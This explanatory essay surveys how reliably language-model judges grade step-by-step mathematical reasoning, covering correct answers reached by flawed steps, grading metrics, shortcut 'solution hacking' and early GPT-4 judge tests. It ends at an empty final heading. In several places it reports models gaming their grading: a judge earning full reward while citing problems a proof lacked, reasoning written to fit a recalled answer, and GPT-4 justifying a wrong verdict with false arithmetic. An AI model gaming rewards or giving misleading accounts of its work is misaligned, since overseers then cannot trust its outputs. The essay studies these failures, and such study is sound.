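# Small reasoning errors behind correct answers, and how reliably language models can grade step-by-step reasoning

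## How one model grades another model's reasoning

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can both write text and grade it. Researchers call a model used for grading a judge. Judges grade other models' answers on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions for comparing models) and supply some of the rewards that developers use to train new models. Their main advantage is that they cost less than human graders, who are also slow and harder to find for difficult problems.

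Much of what judges now grade is reasoning. A model given a mathematics problem usually writes out a solution, with a series of steps and then a final answer, which may be a number, an expression or a choice. The final answer can be right even when a step before it is false, missing or circular. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from school arithmetic. A model had to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. It correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote the nonsensical statement that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied six by two to get 12, which is the correct answer.

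Such a step is a correct-answer flaw. A judge should flag the second step if it reads the reasoning, but it will pass this solution if it only compares the 12 with an answer key.

### What a judge sees and what it returns

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which one model answers a list of questions and a separate model, the judge, grades the responses. The judge's prompt sets out the task and the format of the verdict. It always includes the problem and the solution, often a reference answer (an answer known or presumed to be correct), and sometimes a marking scheme. A prompt in *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026) includes all of these. It tells the judge to act as a professor of statistics, supplies a question, a correct solution and a student's solution, and asks for separate marks from 0 to 5 for correctness, explanation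 of the steps and conceptual understanding.

A reference answer that is presumed correct can be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions of a popular benchmark, and found 15 of them wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3. The reference answer can even come from the judge itself. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of GPT-4 as a judge, proposed this as a remedy for poor grading of mathematics.

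Judges give their verdicts in different forms. Those in *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) reply with a single word, "correct" or "incorrect". In *ProcessBench* (2024), a widely used test of judges, the judge gives the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the judge gives a verdict on each item in a marking scheme and attaches a step number to it. Pairwise judges, one of the common formats in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), pick the better of two responses. They are less useful for grading step-by-step reasoning, since a solution can win a comparison and still contain a false step.

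### Grading the answer and grading the steps

Outcome grading checks only the final answer. A prompt in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) enforces this strictly. The judge must treat the supplied answer as authoritative, may not dispute it after attempting the problem itself, and must accept a response that contains no reasoning. A judge that passes the face-mask solution under these instructions has followed them correctly.

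Process grading evaluates the steps that lead to the final answer, but seeing that answer can distort the grade. The *OCR-MetaReasoning Benchmark* (2026), which tests how models reason about images full of text, instructs its judge not to assess the final answer and removes fields from the judge's input so that a right answer cannot earn credit for bad reasoning. Most problems with grading flawed reasoning behind correct answers arise when the judge is supposed to grade the steps but can also see the final answer.

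Outcome grading takes little work, and Uesato and colleagues think it is appropriate wherever the result can be checked reliably and completely.

One reason is that some solutions, such as proofs, have no final answer to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that rewards for correct answers do not apply to theorem proving. Their judge instead lists the problems it finds in a proof, then scores the proof 1, 0.5 or 0.

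Another reason comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely in future. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the usual reward for mathematics, which is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and −1 if it does not. The face-mask solution would get the same reward as a sound one. When they trained a model with seven billion parameters (a small one by current standards) with this reward, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers that had unreliable reasoning stayed at about 30%. I would not rely on the exact figure, because another language model checked the reasoning.

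 The checker was Qwen3-32B, and whether such a model can be trusted with this task is the very thing in question.

Human graders also find faulty steps behind correct answers, though they often disagree about them. Uesato and colleagues compared a model that learned only from final answers with one that learned from worked solutions. Their final-answer error rates were nearly equal, at 23.5% and 22.3%. But among solutions with correct answers, people found a faulty step in 19.8% of those from the answer-trained model and 11.4% of those from the other. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

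*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues, by contrast, that training encourages correct reasoning even when the reward depends only on the final answer. This is plausible wherever sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, as is usually the case in mathematics, but such training can still reward shortcuts. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a small model for its reasoning, using a marking scheme for each problem. The share of problems from a 2024 competition that it solved with acceptable reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% under answer-only rewards to 62.6%.

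The last reason concerns the people who oversee AI systems. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by the research group Ought, observes that engineers had no earlier launches of the James Webb Space Telescope to go by, but expected it to work because they understood the plan and the parts. Similarly, people might ask an AI system many questions whose outcomes arrive too late to use as a grade, such as the effects of a policy over thirty years. Ought also worries that a capable system trained on outcomes will learn to game the measure. Process grading helps with both problems only to the extent that the written steps affect the result, and Uesato and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning need not match what happens inside it.

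Developers train some judges, called process reward models, to score each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one on 800,000 human labels and multiplied its step probabilities to score a whole solution. Because human labels are expensive, developers often use an automatic substitute, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes. A model continues the solution many times from a given step, and the step's label is the share of continuations that reach the reference answer. This method still grades steps by outcomes, so a false step from which the model usually recovers will get a good label.

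### How to measure a judge

Detection means saying that a solution contains an error, and localization means naming the first wrong step. *ProcessBench* requires models to name only the first wrong step because it is debatable whether later steps are wrong, since a step can follow logically from a false premise.

A judge is less likely to pass a test by luck when it has to locate the error. Ding and colleagues note that a judge given a yes-or-no question can often guess the label without finding the error. Shao and colleagues ran into a similar problem in training, where their judge could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing problems that the proof did not have.

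The main measures of detection are sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of flawed solutions that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of sound solutions that it passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, and chance would give 0.5.

Suppose that 100 solutions all have correct final answers and that 10 of them contain a flaw. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 5 of the flawed solutions and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 sound ones. It classifies 86 solutions correctly (5 flawed and 81 sound), while a judge that passes every solution without reading it classifies 90 correctly.

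| Judge | Flawed solutions flagged (of 10) | Sound solutions passed (of 90) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks, with mistakes | 5 | 81 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Passes everything | 0 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Flags everything | 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The judge that marks everything correct without checking scores best on plain accuracy because flaws are rare in this set. Its accuracy rises as flaws become rarer.

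The same reversal occurs in real data. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compared two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 broke a safety rule. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and the second caught 57%. The second still had the higher accuracy, 0.90 against 0.85, because it raised fewer false alarms among the many harmless responses. Balanced accuracy ranked the first judge higher, 0.81 to 0.75.

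Collot and colleagues have a further argument for this measure, which matters when a judge compares two models. Let *x* be the true share of flawed solutions. The share that the judge reports is

sensitivity × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*).

With the numbers above, the judge marks 14% of solutions as flawed when 10% actually are. For a second model with 30% flawed solutions, it marks 22%. The measured gap between the models is therefore 8 points instead of 20, or 0.4 of its true size. This factor is the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which statisticians call Youden's *J*. *J* equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the two always rank judges in the same order. For the judge that passes everything, *J* is zero and the measured difference between any two models is also zero.

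Balanced accuracy also has a limitation, because it gives misses and false alarms equal weight even when one is more harmful than the other. Of the 14 solutions that the checking judge flagged, only 5 had a flaw, so its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 0.36. This matters to anyone who has to review the flags. Ding and colleagues found that several models had high recall but low precision and objected to trifles such as an unsimplified fraction. They summarize precision and recall in an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two (0.42 in the example). For *ProcessBench*, they instead report the harmonic mean of accuracy on sound solutions and accuracy on flawed ones, which is zero for a judge that passes everything.

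The term "false positive" can mean different things. Mang and colleagues use it for a solution with a right answer and bad reasoning, while Shao and colleagues use it for a judge's approval of a bad proof. In the example above, where a flag counts as positive, it would mean a sound solution that the judge flagged. "Miss" and "false alarm" are less ambiguous terms.

Many studies report agreement with human graders instead, but percent agreement has the same weakness as accuracy. Thakur and colleagues had judges mark short trivia answers with the reference answers in view. One small model, Llama-3 8B, agreed with people well over 80% of the time but scored only 0.59 on Scott's pi, which discounts the agreement expected by chance. Real judges have also leaned toward passing answers, though not as far as a judge that passes everything. Thakur and colleagues estimated that, in cases the judges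 could not settle correctly, GPT-4 Turbo called 69% of the answers correct and Llama-3 70B called 90% correct.

A model judge may miss small flaws when the final answer is correct, and it may be unable to grade reasoning from a model that is equally or more capable. On the second concern, Krumdick and colleagues compare the judge to a student who cannot answer an exam question and so may not grade it reliably without the answer key. But people can find flaws in arguments they could not have produced, and a model judge might do the same.

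## What counts as a reasoning error when the answer is right

Researchers have to decide what counts as a reasoning error before they can ask whether a judge misses any, and this is harder when the final answer is right. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues distinguished final-answer errors, where a model gives the wrong number, from trace errors, where it gives the right number but gets at least one step wrong. They reported the two separately because a program can easily discard solutions with wrong answers, but it is much harder to filter out bad reasoning that leads to a right answer.

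Their human graders looked for the first "major mistake", meaning a step that contains incorrect information or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. This definition counts any false statement as a major mistake, even a harmless one. It does not clearly cover missing steps, which matter little in school arithmetic but a great deal in harder mathematics.

### Kinds of flaw

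A solution can go wrong and still end in the right answer in several ways. The examples in this table are invented.

| Flaw | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two errors that cancel | 17 × 6: 10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 44, and 60 + 44 = 102. | 7 × 6 is 42, and 60 + 44 is 104. |
| Wrong number that does not affect the answer | Is 7 × 13 more than 80? 7 × 13 = 93, so yes. | 7 × 13 is 91. |
| False remark that the answer does not use | 9 is a prime number. 9 + 6 = 15. | 9 is 3 × 3. |
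| Error later repaired | Half of 12 × 12: 12 × 12 = 124. No, it is 144, so half is 72. | The first product is wrong, but the solution corrects it before using it. |
| Missing inference | The smallest value of x² − 6x + 11 is 2. | There is no reason given, such as that the expression equals (x − 3)² + 2. |
| Circular argument | Is the sum of two odd numbers even? It is divisible by 2 because it is even, so yes. | The reason assumes the answer. |
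| Guess presented as a derivation | Find every real solution of x³ + x = 30. Trying 3 gives 27 + 3 = 30, so x = 3. | Nothing rules out other solutions. |

Models sometimes make errors that cancel out. In one problem used by Uesato and colleagues, a baker aims to sell 120 crates of bread and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18. The model gave the total sold as 55 instead of 65 and subtracted it from 120 to get 65. It then treated this 65 as the number sold and subtracted it from 120 to get 55, which is the correct shortfall.

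Repaired errors are the most doubtful entry in the table. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) includes them in a list of defects that a language model compiled, even where the error "does not propagate". But correcting a mistake is good practice, and a judge that penalizes it creates an incentive to leave mistakes uncorrected.

Mang and colleagues had people examine 131 cases of flawed reasoning behind correct answers, all from a small model that had learned only from final answers. The most common flaw, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. The model generalized from a few examples 21 times and made an unproven assumption 18 times. Only 15 cases were errors that had no effect on the answer.

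The remaining 21 were "miracle steps", in which the right result appears without a derivation. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized some answers during training, so these steps may involve less luck than they seem to. When they made the model answer without any reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. They stress that this evidence is only a correlation.

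### Three meanings of "minor"

Graders who call a flaw minor may mean that it is small, that it does not affect the conclusion, or that it is easy to see. A flaw can have one of these properties without the others.

Suppose a proof that √2 + √3 is greater than 3.14 uses the bounds √2 > 1.4 and √3 > 1.7, and adds them to get 3.2. The conclusion is true, since √2 + √3 is about 3.146. But 1.4 + 1.7 is 3.1, which is less than 3.14. Only one digit is wrong, and anyone who checks the addition will see it, but correcting it does not repair the proof, which needs closer estimates of both roots.

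A solution can have a large gap in its reasoning and still reach the right answer. For example, a solver might notice that 1, 1 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 5 are all square numbers and conclude that the first hundred odd numbers add up to 100², or 10,000. The answer is correct, but the solver checked only three cases and didn't prove that the pattern holds for the other 97.

Some short errors are also hard to see. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a certain number was prime. The model auditing the solution accepted this statement, but a human expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867.

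Grading instructions often mix these meanings. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) gives 5 or 6 points out of 7 to a proof with only minor issues that "do not undermine correctness", and lists small calculation mistakes as an example of such issues. The wrong sum in the proof about √2 + √3 is a small calculation mistake that does undermine correctness, so a judge could justify a high or a low mark. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a small model to write proofs, uses a better test. Its grader takes off only one or two points for a small computational mistake if it is easy to fix.

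### How often models reach right answers by wrong reasoning

In an early study, *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?*, Arora, Singh and Mausam (2023) tested GPT-4 on problems from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering institutes and read its reasoning on 100 chosen at random. GPT-4 answered 27 correctly, and its explanation was also correct for 20 of these. The paper reports the share of right answers with wrong reasoning as 28%, although 7 of 27 is 26%. With so few answers, the true share could plausibly be between 13% and 45%. More than half of the problems in the full set were multiple choice, which makes lucky guesses easier.

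Later models that were much better at mathematics did not necessarily do better on this measure. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected DeepSeek-R1's and QwQ-32B's solutions to competition problems. Both models were trained with rewards for correct answers. Graduate students with competition experience graded the reasoning and accepted it only if every step followed from the problem and the steps before it. Of 117 correct answers, 49.6% had sound reasoning. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, none of the 13 correct answers did.

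Mang and colleagues also tested stronger models. GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. But the researchers had chosen problems on which every correct answer from their small model had flawed reasoning, so the rates on ordinary problems are probably lower.

### Shortcuts on frontier science problems

Ren and colleagues studied a narrower kind of flaw, which they call solution hacking. A solution is a hack if its final answer is correct but, at an essential step, it replaces the reasoning that the problem tests with a shortcut that does not establish the answer. They ask three questions to decide this:

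- Does the shortcut replace an essential step, or only an incidental one?
- Does it bypass the ability that the problem tests, or exercise it in another legitimate way?
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that a guess fits some of the conditions?

Trying candidate answers can therefore be acceptable in one solution and a hack in another. One model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, checked that its figure matched, and stopped. It never calculated the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out. In another chemistry problem, a model also tried candidates, but it first derived an equation from the data and used it to exclude the rivals. Ren and colleagues count this solution as clean.

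Ren and colleagues' main mathematical example is less convincing. The problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the number's sixth root, tested nearby numbers for primality and multiplied sequences of primes until a product matched. They call this a hack because a numerical search replaced the number theory they expected. But a number has only one factorization into primes, so the match proves that the answer is right. The solution fails the test only if the problem was meant to assess a different method.

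Eleven models produced 3,528 solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from competitions and from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult expert questions. A panel of three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) identified the hacks by majority vote, without seeing the reference answers. No model judged its own solutions, so when a panel member had written the solution, the other two had to agree that it was a hack. To calibrate the panel, 21 experts with doctorates labeled 300 solutions without knowing what an earlier model auditor had decided. The panel agreed with the experts on 75% of them.

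Hacks made up between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) of the answers that would normally be marked correct. The upper end is somewhat misleading because Ren and colleagues included GPT-4.1 as a deliberately weak reference. The next highest figure was 28.8%, for DeepSeek-V3.2. Excluding hacks also changed the ranking of the models. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 48.1%, but only 38.0% of its solutions were both correct and free of hacks, compared with 41.7% for Kimi K3 and 40.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

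Shortcuts were much more common on hard problems. The panel flagged them in 2.2% of solutions for easy problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, counting both right and wrong answers.

Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, but it seems safer to treat them as estimates that could be wrong in either direction. They reason that the panel missed 39% of the hacks that the experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged only 17% of the clean solutions. With those error rates, however, a panel would overcount hacks whenever their true share was below about 30%, and would report 17% for a model that never took a shortcut. The false-alarm rate must be far lower on easy problems, where the panel flagged almost nothing, so the rate for any particular model is hard to determine. The 8.2% for Gemini may also be low because only two judges graded its solutions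 and both had to agree.

A second experiment supports the view that shortcuts inflate scores. Ren and colleagues told three of the models to commit to a method before solving each problem, and to give up if they could not derive the answer. The models gave up on 22.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of solutions that were both correct and free of hacks fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost accuracy had come from answers that the panel considered hacks.

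### What deserves a penalty

Searching for false steps would have missed some of these shortcuts, because a numerical search can be carried out without a mistake. Ren and colleagues gave an ordinary step checker 226 solutions with correct answers. It passed 15% of the hacks and flagged 53% of the clean solutions for local slips. Those flags are correct if a judge should penalize harmless slips, and false alarms otherwise.

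One argument for penalizing these errors is that people may use the steps themselves. Uesato and colleagues give the example of education, where students need correct steps as well as the answer. Another is that a slip that is harmless in one problem may matter in the next. Mang and colleagues describe a solution that finds *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for the absolute value of *x*. The answer is right, but the same mistake would give a wrong answer to almost any other question about *x*.

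The case for penalizing omitted steps depends partly on who wrote the solution. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of model-written proofs with human grades, passes a proof that skips a step needing little reasoning. It fails a proof that presents a step as trivial when the reason is not obvious, or that outlines a method but leaves out the heavy algebra. The models were told not to skip steps, and the graders were told to assume that a model that skipped a step could not supply it. This assumption seems reasonable for models that sometimes recall an answer and then write a derivation to fit it.

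But penalizing harmless slips can discourage full explanations. When Mang and colleagues rewarded a model for its reasoning, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, but errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. They attribute the rise to longer derivations, which leave more room for small mistakes. A judge that weighted every flaw equally would miss much of the improvement from the drop in miracle steps.

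It can also be reasonable to tolerate gaps when the reader is an expert. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) contains two grading policies that differ on this point. The policy for olympiad solutions treats a missing argument as substantial if it is nontrivial and the result depends on it, even when the final answer is correct. The policy for expert-level mathematics treats such a gap as minor if the solution states the needed claim and gives a coherent route to it, unless the grader finds a specific reason the route fails. A judge could therefore be right to flag an omission under the first policy and to pass the same omission under the second.

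Some of the dispute would disappear if judges reported every flaw and said separately whether the conclusion depended on it. A teacher could then act on all the flaws, and a mathematician only on those that affect the conclusion. Most studies instead record only a pass or fail, and their failure rates depend heavily on how serious a flaw must be to count as a failure.

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on 200 olympiad-level inequalities. One judge checked the final answer, and four others each looked for one kind of faulty step. On average, 6.8% of solutions failed for miscalculation, 26.9% for unjustified numerical approximation, 59.7% for generalizing from particular cases and 85.0% for logical gaps. These rates include solutions with wrong answers. Grok 3 mini got 71.5% of the final answers right, but only 6.0% of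 its solutions passed all five judges. More than nine in ten of its correct answers failed on their reasoning, mostly for faults that a check of the arithmetic alone would not have counted.

The reported rate of flawed reasoning also depends on the numerical threshold used. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that 50% to 69% of correct answers from three small models had flawed reasoning, meaning a score below 0.8 on the paper's measure of reasoning quality. A lower threshold would produce a lower rate from the same solutions.

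Graders can disagree even when they follow the same instructions. In a study by Uesato and colleagues, two people graded each correct-answer solution and agreed on 87% of them, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34. Kappa was 0.92 when graders had to name the first wrong step in solutions to problems that the model usually got wrong, although this figure is slightly inflated because the researchers had removed the least consistent graders. The researchers attribute the difference to the kinds of errors involved, since a solution with a wrong answer often contains one clear mistake, while an error behind a right answer can be more subtle.

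## What the early tests of GPT-4 as a judge showed

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and researchers soon began to use it as a judge. One observation about GPT-4 in this role is that it overlooks small flaws in solutions with correct answers, although people catch them easily. This combines four claims:

- The judge misses errors.
- It misses small errors in particular.
- A correct final answer makes it miss more of them.
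- People do better.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a judge might miss large errors as often as small ones, or people might miss the same errors as the judge.

It is hard to say who first observed that a correct answer can hide a reasoning mistake from a GPT-4 judge, because the early studies each state only part of this. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) warned in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* that grading only the final result can hide logical errors in the steps, which is a criticism of answer keys, not of GPT-4. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) came closer in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They noted that reasoning can contain a mistake and still reach the correct answer, that GPT-4 struggled to find mistakes, and that people without special expertise could find them. But they made these points separately and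 never claimed that a correct answer hides a mistake from the judge.

The tests below date from 2023 and 2024. They are evidence about GPT-4 and its contemporaries, which much stronger models have since replaced.

### Did GPT-4 miss errors?

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, and included a small test on ten mathematics questions. GPT-4 compared answers from two weak models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, once in each order, for a total of 20 judgments. It called a wrong answer correct in 14 of them. Ten questions are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, but it was clearly not close to zero.

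GPT-4 sometimes misgraded answers to problems that it could solve. In one problem, a man buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. Of the two models being graded, one answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 declared $295 correct, then wrote out a calculation in which 100, 90 and 90 added up to 295. When the researchers gave it the question alone, it answered $280. Since GPT-4 gave its verdict before doing the arithmetic, the calculation may have been only a justification for that verdict.

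Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures from 14 to 6. In one of the remaining cases, the question was how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. One answer correctly listed the integers from −14 to 4 but counted 20 instead of 19. GPT-4 was supposed to work independently, but it copied this solution almost word for word, including the miscount. Failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 answered the question in a separate conversation and then received its own answer as a reference. In later tests, solving first did not always help much. On *JudgeBench* (2024), where judges choose between two responses, a judge built on GPT-4o (a successor to GPT-4) wrote its own answer first but scored only 57% overall, slightly better than guessing.

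Tyen and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could find a wrong step, rather than a wrong final answer as in the MT-Bench test. Their collection, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 solutions that another model, PaLM 2, wrote to five kinds of puzzle, including sorting words, keeping track of shuffled objects and closing nested brackets. A judge scored a point only if it named the first wrong step or correctly said there was none.

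GPT-4 scored 39.8% when it read a whole solution and gave one verdict, and 52.9% when it gave a verdict on each step. When it also had to reason about each step before the verdict, it scored 43.4% overall, with scores ranging from 10% on logical deduction to 91% on shuffled objects. Checking more closely also produced more false alarms. On mistake-free solutions to bracket puzzles, GPT-4 correctly reported no mistake 98% of the time when it gave a single verdict, and 14% of the time when it reasoned about every step. Tyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because each additional verdict is another chance to report a mistake.

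These scores measure how well GPT-4 located errors, so it may have detected some errors but given the wrong location. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) measured detection instead. Its benchmark, ReaLMistake, contains 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B to three tasks, with errors labeled by experts. The table shows the share of flawed GPT-4 responses that each grader flagged. The GPT-4 judge is the January 2024 version, and the responses come from the June 2023 version.

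| Task that GPT-4 had attempted | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a mathematics problem to order and solve it | 59.5% | 35.9% | 81.8% |
| Check each part of a claim against evidence | 11.9% | 38.6% | 95.5% |
| Decide whether a question can be answered | 12.6% | 26.4% | 86.4% |

About 62% of the responses contained an error, so a judge that flagged 62% of them at random would have caught more errors than GPT-4 did. It would also have raised many more false alarms, since between 88% and 95% of GPT-4's flags were right. Across the 12 models that Kamoi and colleagues tested, stronger ones generally had higher precision and lower recall on GPT-4's responses. This could mean that strong models needed more evidence before flagging an error. But small changes to the prompt hardly affected their recall, so asking them to be stricter would not be enough to raise it.

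ReaLMistake is weaker evidence about reasoning than it appears from the table, because only 22% to 26% of GPT-4's responses contained a reasoning error. Many of the other errors were false statements of fact or ignored instructions, such as leaving out a phrase the mathematics problem had to include. Kamoi and colleagues do not report recall for reasoning errors alone.

GPT-4 did better when researchers planted the errors. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, answer 500 prompts and then insert 22 types of error into the answers, which students checked. GPT-4-Turbo then scored the original and altered answers separately, and an error counted as missed if the altered answer did not get a lower score. It missed 22% of the reasoning errors, compared with 67% to 73% of the errors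 in factual answers, instruction following and long-form writing.

| Planted reasoning error | Number | Missed without a reference | Missed with the original as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 149 | 19% | 4% |
| Number copied wrongly from the question | 83 | 17% | 5% |
| Wrong final answer after a correct solution | 97 | 44% | 1% |
| Wrong unit | 77 | 14% | 13% |
| Wrong formula | 88 | 17% | 1% |
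| All reasoning errors | 494 | 22% | 4% |

The much better results in the last column are based on an easier standard, which counts an error as missed only if GPT-4-Turbo gave the damaged answer full marks. With a reference, GPT-4-Turbo was also harsher on sound answers. Doddapaneni and colleagues included 516 changes that should not affect the score, such as paraphrases. GPT-4-Turbo left the score unchanged for 83% of them without a reference, but gave full marks to only 63% with one. If these figures hold for reasoning questions, which made up only part of that set, balanced accuracy was about 0.80 with or without a reference.

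### Did it miss small errors in particular?

None of these studies varied the size of an error while keeping everything else the same, so the evidence is indirect.

GPT-4 also accepted much larger errors than the miscounted integers. Another problem in the MT-Bench study stated that oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, then asked whether it followed that bananas cost more than both. Two models answered that this was false, and one of them claimed that oranges costing less than bananas contradicts bananas costing more than oranges. GPT-4 called both answers accurate, although it solved the problem correctly when it saw the question alone.

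Tests with planted errors show no clear effect of error size either. Using the wrong formula is usually a more serious mistake than getting a sum wrong, but GPT-4-Turbo missed 17% of wrong formulas and 19% of wrong sums. The comparison is rough, because a wrong sum can sometimes change the answer more than a wrong formula does.

Doddapaneni and colleagues found signs that GPT-4-Turbo noticed some errors without penalizing them. When it had to explain its score, it did not lower the score for 124 of the reasoning errors. GPT-3.5-Turbo read those explanations and found that 47 of them mentioned an error. In these cases GPT-4-Turbo may have considered the error too minor to penalize, rather than overlooking it. The scoring scale can also let a noticed error go unpenalized, because a judge with only three possible scores cannot make a small deduction. With such a scale and a detailed marking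 scheme, GPT-4-Turbo did not penalize 33% of reasoning errors. Widening the scale to five points helped slightly.

In ReaLMistake, GPT-4 flagged 87%, 55% and 62% of Llama 2's flawed responses on the three tasks, far more than it flagged of GPT-4's. This gap doesn't clearly support the claim about small errors. Llama 2 was the weaker model, so its errors may have been more obvious, but then Claude 3 Opus should also have found them easier to flag. Claude did better on Llama 2's responses than on GPT-4's only in the mathematics task (73% against 36%), and did worse in the other two. GPT-4 may instead have had particular trouble with errors of the kind it makes itself.

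### Did a correct final answer make it worse?

BIG-Bench Mistake has suitable data for testing this. Tyen and colleagues' example of a labeled mistake comes from a solution with a correct final answer, though they do not point this out. PaLM 2 had to put "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" in alphabetical order. Its fourth step gave the order as "credulity", "phone", "ponderosa", leaving out "hypochlorite", but its final answer listed all four words in the correct order.

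In some of the puzzles, solutions with right answers often contained mistakes. For logical deduction, the researchers selected 300 solutions, 255 with wrong final answers and 45 with right ones. Annotators found a mistake in 294 of the 300. So even if every solution with a wrong answer contained a mistake, at least 39 of the 45 with right answers did too. The same subtraction gives minimums of 11 of 45 for word sorting and 5 of 45 for shuffled objects.

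But Tyen and colleagues did not report how often GPT-4 found the mistakes in these solutions. In a note to their main results, they promise scores split by whether the final answer was correct, but in the appendix they split them by whether the solution contained a mistake. On logical deduction, GPT-4 located 197 of the 294 mistakes (67%) when it judged each step. That total could include all 39 of the mistakes behind right answers or none of them.

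The researchers also tested whether reporting a mistake predicted a wrong final answer. On this test, a judge loses points for correctly flagging a flawed solution that ends in the right answer. The score was a weighted average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. On logical deduction, a judge that recognized every flawed solution would score about 82, assuming that all the solutions with wrong answers were flawed. GPT-4 scored higher, at 84.5, when it gave a single verdict per solution.

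Some of the planted errors were the reverse case, in which the steps are right and the final answer is wrong. GPT-4-Turbo missed 44% of these, a higher share than for any other type of reasoning error. The three other general-purpose models that Doddapaneni and colleagues tested also missed this type most often, at 63% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 64% for Claude 3 Opus and 88% for Llama 3 70B. These judges were evidently not just checking the final answer. Sound steps seem to have made a wrong answer look right, and a right answer might similarly make a false step look sound. The study cannot confirm the second effect, because it does not separate the false steps that changed the final answer from those that left it correct.

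Another study suggests that judges also responded to how convincing a solution looked. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested openly available models rather than GPT-4. They gave each model two solutions to a mathematics problem and asked whether both, one or neither was correct. The best judge overall, Llama 3.1 70B, was right 90% of the time on school arithmetic and 61% on competition problems. The four strongest judges were right more than 95% of the time when both solutions were correct, and had the most trouble when both were wrong.

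When exactly one solution was correct, the judges' accuracy depended heavily on which model had written it. As a judge, Llama 3.1 70B was right almost every time in some tests where the better of the two models had written the correct solution, but when the weaker model had written it, the judges' accuracy was often below 20%. Stephan and colleagues suspect that better models write more convincingly. They also predicted 70% to 75% of the verdicts from simple features of style, such as sequences of parts of speech, and concluded that the judges largely ignored the reasoning. That conclusion is too strong, because better models write differently and are also right more often, so features of style would partly predict even a perfect judge's verdicts.

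The study counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, so a judge received full credit for passing a solution with a right answer and bad reasoning. The results therefore do not show whether a right answer hid a false step.

### Did people do better?

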